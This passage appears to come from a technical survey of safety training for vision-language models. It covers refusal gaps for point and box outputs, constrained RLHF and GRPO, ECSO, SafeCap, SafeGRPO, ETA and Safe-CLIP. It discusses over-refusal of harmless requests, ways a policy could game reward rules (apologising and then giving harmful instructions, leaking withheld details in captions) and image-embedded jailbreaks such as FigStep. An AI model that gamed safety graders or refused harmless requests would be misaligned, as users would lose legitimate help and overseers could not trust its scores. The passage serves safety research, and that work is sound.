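The form of the output also matters. Many vision-language models can answer with a point or box marking a place in the image, which a robot or program can then act on. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests as often when asked for a point or box as when asked for text. They built 15,401 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair use the same image and harmful question, but one asks for an answer in text and the other for a point or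 box.

In one example, the question asks which group of people in a street scene uses drugs. The model said in text that nothing in the image was evidence of drug use, but it drew a box when asked for one.

The table gives average refusal rates for five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Molmo2-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B.

| Kind of harm | Pairs | Refused in text (%) | Refused as point or box (%) | Gap (points) |
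|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (VLSU) | 659 | 62.9 | 19.4 | 43.5 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ-V) | 14,578 | 75.9 | 16.7 | 59.2 |
| Physical danger (Asimov-2.0) | 164 | 43.8 | 12.7 | 31.1 |

Every model refused less often with points and boxes, for every kind of harm. The true gap may be larger, because empty answers and boxes on obviously irrelevant objects counted as refusals, and some of these may have been failures to find the target. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the responses and was also one of the models tested.

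VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype questions, the reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model marked a target in more than 99% of cases. Telling models to refuse dangerous requests didn't close this gap between reasoning and answer, even when the instructions included dummy coordinates to use for refusals.

Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on a mixture of 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and 1,548 ordinary localisation tasks. The results below are for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that refuses in plain text.

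| Kind of harm | Refused in text before (%) | After (%) | Refused as point or box before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 78.0 | 92.9 | 9.7 | 96.5 |
| Stereotypes | 88.8 | 93.0 | 15.0 | 92.8 |
| Physical danger | 45.7 | 79.9 | 4.9 | 68.9 |

None of the training examples came from Asimov-2.0, so the last row shows that the refusals carried over to a new kind of harm. The model's ability to point at things stayed about the same (65.5% before and 65.4% after). The main drawback was over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which rose from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions that look risky.

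The results depended on the choice of examples. When all the safety examples required text answers, refusals of point and box requests fell to between 0% and 3%, lower than before training. This version had only 20 refusal examples, compared with 100 in the version with only points and boxes, but they still raised text refusals on two of the three tests. Without the harmless lookalikes in training, the model refused every harmless point or box request in the stereotype set.

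Rewards for locating objects, such as the overlap score in Generalized CycleGRPO, give credit for marking the right place, whatever the purpose of the request. A developer who adds safety examples only as text conversations shouldn't expect them to make this kind of output safe.

### Making safety a separate cost

One way to prevent a loss of safety is to measure it separately during training. Ji and colleagues argue that a single preference label can't measure safety well, because an annotator choosing between a detailed harmful answer and a safe refusal must trade helpfulness against safety. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts about images in 20 categories of harm. It has separate labels for which of two answers is more helpful, which is safer, and whether the harm is minor, moderate or severe.

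Two models learn from these labels. The reward model R scores helpfulness, and the cost model C scores harm. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful, the cost model minimises

$$L_C = -\log \sigma\left(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\right) - k\left[\log \sigma\left(s_w C(y_w)\right) + \log \sigma\left(s_l C(y_l)\right)\right]$$

Here s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, and k sets the weight of the second part. The first part teaches the model to rank answers, like an ordinary reward model. The second part teaches it to give harmful answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs. A constraint needs this boundary at zero because ranking two harmful answers correctly doesn't show that both are harmful.

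The policy should then maximise the reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. Safe RLHF-V turns this into

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\right]$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's average reward and cost. The multiplier λ determines how heavily harm counts, and training adjusts it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b),\ 0,\ \nu_{\max}\right)$$

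With a limit b of 0 and a step size α of 0.1, an average cost of 0.5 raises λ by 0.05 at each step, so harmful answers are penalized more heavily. Once the average cost falls to −0.2, λ drops by 0.02 per step, and helpfulness carries more weight in training. The cap $\nu_{\max}$ is there because training sometimes collapsed when λ grew without limit. When λ was fixed, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. An adaptive λ brought win rates for both safety and helpfulness to near 70%, whatever its starting value.

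Safe RLHF-V beat the untrained Qwen2-VL on all five tests, with win rates of 0.605 to 0.780 for safety and 0.578 to 0.873 for helpfulness. LLaVA-1.5 also improved on both measures on every test. Training LLaVA-1.5 by DPO on the safety labels alone made it even safer on every test, so the constraint's advantage is that helpfulness improves too. The method needs a lot of data. With 5,000 labelled pairs, the cost model ranked only 54.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 82.2% for the reward model, and it needed 15,000 to reach 79.3%. The training also controls only the average cost, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

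GRPO needs further changes before a constraint works. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, sets limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of harmless requests, with a multiplier for each. On a harmful request, if $p_i$ is the scorer's probability that answer i gives harmful help, the reward with its penalty is

$$r_i = 1 - (1 + \lambda)\,p_i$$

Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 with λ = 0, and 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0 with λ = 4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0 in both cases. Raising the multiplier therefore doesn't affect the policy. One solution is to normalise the reward and the penalty separately and apply the multiplier afterwards, much as BalCapRL does with its three rewards.

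A scorer can also rank answers well and still get the overall rate wrong. Han's scorer estimated the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when it was 2%. The policy therefore appeared to exceed the 10% limit, and training pushed it to refuse less, against the purpose of the harm limit. Han corrected this by using about 200 labelled answers per question to convert the scores to realistic rates. A limit on hallucinations or privacy leaks would need the same correction, because scorers such as CLIPScore don't output rates.

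Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B with these changes. The share of harmful answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts fell to 4.8%, averaged over three runs, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO and 7.6% for a limit based on the uncorrected scores. On 100 held-out harmless queries, over-refusal rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. The experiment rewarded safe and helpful answers rather than faithful captions, and nobody has yet shown that the limits would hold alongside a caption reward.

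A separate safety objective can reduce faithfulness. In the MultiTrust-X comparison, VLGuard lowered LLaVA-1.5's basic truthfulness score from 54.1 to 48.0. Another MultiTrust-X experiment compared models trained on the same number of examples from VLGuard and from SPA-VL, which contains fewer refusals. The VLGuard model resisted 99.6% of jailbreaks that used images, while the SPA-VL model resisted 57.5%. But the VLGuard model scored lower at identifying risks in a picture, 67.3 against 76.8, and often began with "I'm sorry" even though the question was harmless. A safety reward also doesn't measure factual accuracy. The caption reward in *SafeCap* (2026), for example, relies on a reader that can't see the image, so it can't by itself detect a false description.

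## Training models to describe the image before a safety decision

Better captions could also make a model safer, because the model can judge some requests only if it recognises what the image shows. In an example from *SafeCap*, a user sends two pictures and asks how to buy the object in the first from the platform in the second. The words alone are harmless, but the pictures show a pistol and an underground marketplace.

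The same example shows that a model can recognize harmful content and still answer unsafely. Before safety training, the model's caption correctly described the pistol and a marketplace for illicit goods, but its answer then explained how to make the purchase.

### Replacing the image with text

Developers usually build vision-language models on language models that already refuse harmful requests in text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, tested whether vision-language models still refuse when the request comes with an image. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. Four of the five models gave harmless responses only about 20% of the time with the picture, but all five came close to 100% without it.

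The models were much better at recognising harmful responses than at avoiding them. Gou and colleagues collected 1,000 responses, half of them safe, and two of the models classified more than 95% correctly. Their method, ECSO, uses both findings and needs no training:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
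3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image, with the request in view.
4. It answers again from the caption and the request, without the image and with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

On MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harmful content is in the picture, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate of harmless responses from 48.8% to 86.4%. (The published table gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its eight category scores average 48.8%, which also matches the reported gain of 37.6 points.)

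Removing the image may matter less than the method's name suggests. On VLSafe, ECSO reached 91.8%, a gain of about 71 points, but it still reached 85.6% when Gou and colleagues left the image in at the last step. Most of that gain must come from other parts of the procedure, such as the second attempt and the instruction to be harmless. Removing the image made a bigger difference on MM-SafetyBench.

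The caption can also leave out something the answer depends on. In one case, a general caption led to a wrong answer because it didn't mention the positions of two elephants, which the question was about. A caption written for that question included the positions and led to the right answer. On MMBench, a test of general ability, the model in this comparison scored 66.5 without ECSO, 66.1 with it and 65.8 with general captions. These losses are small partly because ECSO flagged only about 4% of the answers, so most questions didn't reach the caption step.

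An omission from the caption is more serious when the request is harmful. If the caption calls a pistol "a metal object", the model has nothing to refuse in the last step. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO also depends on how well the underlying language model refuses harmful text.

Later results with ECSO are mixed. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ECSO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average safety score from 35.8 to 27.4. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average on three jailbreak tests from 89.3 to 95.7. The two groups used different models, tests and scoring rules, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

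### How SafeCap trains the caption and the answer

SafeCap, published in August 2026, trains the model to write a caption between two tags before every answer. The model still has the image as input when it answers, unlike in ECSO's last step. Training uses GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no penalty for drift. The prompts come from SPA-VL, a public collection of safety data about images.

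Training uses three rewards. The format reward is 1 if the output has exactly one complete caption and an answer, and ends within the length limit. Otherwise it is 0, and the rollout gets no other reward.

For the answer reward, a judge model gives the answer a score u for usefulness and a score h for risk, both from 0 to 5:

$$R_{\text{ans}} = u\,\gamma^{h}$$

With γ set to 0.35, each extra point of risk cuts the reward by 65%. The table applies the formula to invented answers to the pistol request, with plausible scores.

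| Answer | u | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, explains why and describes legal ways to buy a firearm | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Refuses and says a little about the topic | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gives a useful answer with some harmful details | 5 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Gives complete harmful instructions | 5 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Refuses without engaging | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The useful safe answer receives almost 20 times the reward of the useful risky one. SafeCap uses multiplication instead of subtracting a penalty for risk because subtraction can produce negative rewards, which might encourage empty captions and generic refusals.

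But at the bottom of the table, the formula gives complete harmful instructions a slightly higher reward than a bare refusal, because the judge's instructions give 0 for usefulness to a refusal that doesn't engage with the request. GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so if a group contained only these two kinds of answer, the answer reward would favour the harmful instructions. The problem doesn't arise when the refusal includes an explanation.

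The caption reward uses a text-only reader, an idea borrowed from CapRL. The reader, Qwen3-4B, receives the caption and the original request and writes its own answer. The judge then compares this with the policy's answer. The agreement score g is 1 if both answers recognise a risk, or if neither does and neither gives unsafe advice. Otherwise it is 0. The judge also rates how detailed the caption is, from 0 to 5, and this score, u(c), is multiplied by g:

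$$R_{\text{cap}} = g\,u(c)$$

Suppose the policy refuses to help buy the pistol. If its caption mentions only "a metal object and a shopping site", the reader will probably explain how to order the object, in which case g is 0 and the caption earns no points. If the caption names the pistol and the illegal market, the reader will probably refuse too, in which case a caption with a detail score of 4 earns 4 points.

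SafeCap normalises the three rewards separately within each group, much as BalCapRL does, and then adds them with a weight of 1 for the answer reward and 0.5 for each of the other two.

### The gains depend on the comparison

The developers trained four versions of Qwen3.5, with 2 billion or 4 billion parameters. Two started from instruction-tuned models and two from "Base" models. The table shows their average scores on five safety tests, where higher is safer.

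| Model | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, caption first | Trained, caption first | Gain over caption first | Gain over direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 51.2 | 42.0 | 46.0 | +4.0 | −5.2 |
| 2B-Base | 35.0 | 41.7 | 45.4 | +3.7 | +10.4 |
| 4B | 57.0 | 50.4 | 57.1 | +6.6 | +0.1 |
| 4B-Base | 38.3 | 40.4 | 59.4 | +19.0 | +21.1 |

The reported gains of 3.7 to 19.0 points compare each trained model with an untrained one that also writes a caption first. Asking the instruction-tuned models for a caption had already made them less safe. The 2B model averaged 51.22 when it answered directly and 41.99 when it wrote a caption first, and training recovered less than half of that loss. Training only brought the 4B model back to its direct-answer average. The trained Base models beat their untrained versions, whether those wrote a caption first or answered directly.

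Models score higher on most of the tests by blocking harmful requests. MSSBench also counts refusing a safe request as an error, and the two 4B models did slightly worse on it after training. The 4B-Base model fell from 52.9 to 49.3. About half of that model's 19-point gain came from FigStep, a test that puts harmful instructions in the image as an unfinished list. The model's score on FigStep rose from 35.8 to 84.0.

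A model can also score as safe on FigStep because it fails at the task. The 2B-Base model's score fell from 50.2 to 39.6 after training, but the earlier score was misleading. Of the 81 responses that changed from safe to harmful in a matched comparison, 66 were cases where the untrained model had only described a blank list.

The trained models kept their visual ability overall. On six vision tests, the trained 2B model with captions averaged 52.0, compared with 48.5 for the untrained model answering directly. The other three trained models averaged within 0.3 points of their untrained versions answering directly.

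The developers also trained 4B-Base with supervised fine-tuning and with DPO, using the same data and number of steps. When they wrote captions first, these models averaged 43.2 and 41.4 on safety, compared with 59.4 for SafeCap, so the data alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the developers did not train a model with GRPO and the same answer reward but no caption, which would have shown more directly how much captioning contributes.

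### What each reward contributes

The ablations suggest that the answer reward matters more than the caption reward. The table shows how many points the safety average fell when the developers removed one part of the method. In the last column, the text-only reader answers from the policy's captions.

| Part removed | Direct answer | Caption first | Text-only reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 |
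| Caption reward | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| Separate normalisation | −2.7 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

The 4B-Base model's 19-point gain probably comes less from captions that convey danger better than from learning to act on what it has already recognised. The reader's results also support this. Qwen3-4B had a safety average of 42.8 with captions from the untrained 4B-Base model and 39.6 with captions from the trained model, even though the caption reward was supposed to help this reader reach safe decisions. A larger reader, Qwen3-14B, scored 44.3 with the trained model's captions. The pistol example is also consistent with this explanation, since the untrained model's caption was already good enough.

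The developers also tested different values of γ, which sets how strongly the reward discounts risk. In a run stopped early, lowering γ to 0.20 raised the safety average by 1.7 points and lowered the vision average by about half a point. Raising it to 0.50 lowered the safety average by 1.5 points.

Subtracting a penalty for risk from the reward improved safety over the main version, by 5.1 points when the model captioned the image first, but lowered vision scores. The refusal rate also rose, from 55.2% to 63.4% on FigStep and from 21.7% to 29.6% on VLSBench, another test of harmful requests. The developers suggest that some of the safety gain came from refusing more often.

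More refusals are a problem only if the model refuses harmless requests, and there is little evidence on whether it does. With the subtractive reward, refusals rose from 0.9% to 1.8% on MM-Vet and from 0.3% to 0.4% on BLINK, but both contain ordinary visual questions that a model has little reason to refuse. MOSSBench would have been a better test. The developers also don't report refusal rates for the untrained models, so it's hard to say how much of SafeCap's own gain comes from refusing more.

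### A judge that cannot see the image

SafeCap's caption judge doesn't receive the image and is instructed not to assess whether the caption is correct. The detail score measures how much concrete information the caption contains. For the photograph of the sleeping dog, adding "a red rug covers the floor" could raise the score even if there is no rug.

The agreement score doesn't fix this. Suppose the policy mistakes a toy for a pistol and refuses a harmless request. The reader sees the word "pistol" in the caption and refuses too, so g is 1 and the false caption gets its full reward. The judge of the final answer doesn't see the image either, only the request and the response. No part of the reward compares the text with the image, whereas CapRL's questions at least come from the image.

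The developers deliberately left the image out of the reward, because a second vision model would have added its own mistakes. They read rollouts throughout training and saw no systematic hallucination. The stable vision scores also suggest that the model kept using the image. But they didn't run a hallucination benchmark such as CHAIR or AMBER, so it is unknown whether the captions became more or less faithful.

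The caption can also reveal information that the model withholds from its answer. The detail score rewards captions that include visible text, but the safety tests cover only the final answer. With the parcel label, for example, the model could copy the address into the caption and then refuse to say who lives there. The developers argue that repeating harmful content from the user's own picture adds nothing new. This argument is less convincing when the user couldn't read the label or hadn't noticed it. An application could hide the caption, but the published tests don't show whether this is necessary.

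### Rewarding safety labels and image grounding

SafeGRPO, from Rong and colleagues, also has the model describe the image first, but gives the description no reward of its own. The model then labels the image, the text and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe, and refuses or answers accordingly. Rong and colleagues built a set of about 3,000 examples with GPT-5's labels as the correct ones. If F is 1 for correctly formatted output and 0 otherwise, the reward is

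$$R = F\left(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}\right)$$

If the label for the combination is wrong, $R_{\text{tag}}$ and $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ are both 0. If it is right, $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct image label and 0.25 for a correct text label. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model also refuses or answers as it should.

Suppose the correct labels for the pistol request are unsafe for the images, safe for the text and unsafe for the combination. A model that gets only the image label wrong and then refuses receives a reward of 0.875. One that gets every label right but explains how to buy the pistol receives 0.5, and one that labels the combination safe and then refuses receives 0. The reward therefore depends on the image in a way that SafeCap's does not, though only through a label of safe or unsafe.

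A program detects refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". A policy could exploit this rule, because a response that apologised and then gave harmful instructions would count as a refusal. GPT-4o-mini judged the test responses separately, and the results don't suggest that the policy did this. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average on three jailbreak tests rose from 89.3 to 99.0, while refusals of harmless MOSSBench questions fell from 21% to 20%. POPE accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.2% on this model but fell by 0.3 points on the 4B model, so the method seems to have had little effect on hallucination.

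SafeCap's developers compared it with SafeGRPO on SafeGRPO's data, starting from Qwen3.5-4B-Base. With direct answers, SafeCap had a safety average of 46.9 and SafeGRPO 45.0. With captions first, the gap was much wider, 55.1 against 41.3. But SafeGRPO may have been at a disadvantage, because it trains a model to reason through its safety labels and neither test format included them.

SaFeR-VLM, from Yi and colleagues, comes closer to rewarding faithfulness and safety together. Its reward model takes the image as input and scores both the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 10, on criteria that include safety, factual accuracy and how well the text is grounded in the image. It deducts 2 to 4 points for missing or vague grounding, and caps both scores at 4 for a hallucination, even if the response is safe.

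When a rollout is unsafe, the policy explains what was wrong and writes a corrected answer. Training then uses both. On six safety benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average safety score rose from 35.8 to 70.2 and its helpfulness score from 48.3 to 79.0. Rewarding only the answer gave a safety score of 58.6. Adding the reasoning reward raised it to 63.8, and adding the corrections raised it to 70.2.

Yi and colleagues did not test the method without the hallucination cap or report a hallucination benchmark, so their results don't show whether penalizing false descriptions improved safety. Using a single score also lets better grounding offset weaker safety, unlike constrained training, which sets a separate limit on harm.

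### CLIP as a detector of unsafe images

*ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses CLIP similarity for safety without training. It compares the image with a text that lists common kinds of unsafe content, and flags the image if the cosine similarity is 0.16 or more. It also scores the response with a text-only reward model, and flags the response if the score is low. It intervenes only if it has flagged both.

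The model then starts again with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant," which makes a refusal more likely. For each new sentence it writes five candidates, and ETA keeps the one with the highest score:

$$S_i = \alpha_i \max\left(\cos(I, s_i),\, 0\right) + S_{\text{post}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the candidate for sentence i, and $S_{\text{post}}$ is the text reward model's score for the whole response so far. The weight $\alpha_i$ is 0 for the first sentence and 1/i after that, so similarity to the image counts for less as the response goes on.

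ETA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses on SPA-VL from 46.0% to 17.0%, while ECSO lowered it to 23.4%. ETA lowered the rate from 97.5% to 22.5% on images and text manipulated to break the model's safeguards, while ECSO lowered it only to 95.0%.

Using CLIP to choose sentences made little difference. On SPA-VL, adding the similarity term changed the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 17.0% and the helpfulness score from 8.38 to 8.50 out of 10. This is limited evidence that favouring text that matches the image does little harm when another score controls safety, but ETA only selects sentences and doesn't train the model on them.

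The image detector has weaknesses too. Ding and colleagues tested it on 100 everyday photographs from COCO and 100 images from MM-SafetyBench, and its scores separated the two sets well. But MM-SafetyBench uses generated pictures and images of printed text, so CLIP may have partly detected the difference in style. The rule can also miss harmful requests about harmless pictures. One VLSafe example pairs a photograph of a skier with a request for ways to hurt people with skis. If CLIP doesn't flag the photograph, ETA leaves the harmful answer unchanged.

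### Encoders that treat unsafe content as safe

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) changes the encoder itself. The researchers wanted CLIP to ignore violence, nudity, weapons and other unsuitable content, so that systems built on CLIP would retrieve or generate less of it. They built 165,000 groups of four items, each starting from a safe image and its caption in COCO. A language model wrote an unsafe version of each caption, and an image generator made a matching picture.

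Let t and v be the safe caption and image, and t* and v* their unsafe versions. $T_0$ and $V_0$ are CLIP's original text and image encoders, and T and V are the fine-tuned ones. The aim is

$$T(t^*) \approx T_0(t) \qquad V(v^*) \approx V_0(v)$$

Each unsafe item should get nearly the same vector as its safe counterpart. Other parts of the loss keep the vectors of safe items close to where they were. SafeR-CLIP, a later method, moves unsafe items towards the most similar safe ones instead of fixed counterparts, to change the encoder less.

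The following comparison is inferred from the two methods' training aims, since neither was designed as a reward for captions. The table shows whether each caption would get a high similarity score if ordinary CLIP worked well and Safe-CLIP fully achieved its aim. It assumes that the safe counterpart of "a man holding a gun" is "a man holding a phone".

| Image | Caption | Ordinary CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
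|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a gun | a man holding a gun | High | High |
| Man with a gun | a man holding a phone | Lower | High |
| Man with a phone | a man holding a phone | High | High |
| Man with a phone | a man holding a gun | Lower | High |

Safe-CLIP would therefore not penalise the accurate caption of the gun, but would score the false, harmless caption just as high. It would also fail to penalise a caption that invents a gun. One of its losses encourages this by training the encoder to match unsafe captions with safe images.

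The fine-tuning won't be perfect in practice, and it could move the image of the gun all the way to its safe counterpart but the caption only part of the way. The accurate caption would then score below the harmless one, and training on that reward would teach the policy to call the gun a phone. The same risk should apply to SafeR-CLIP, because it also moves unsafe content towards safe content. A policy trained with rewards from either encoder could lose the details it needs to recognise a dangerous request.
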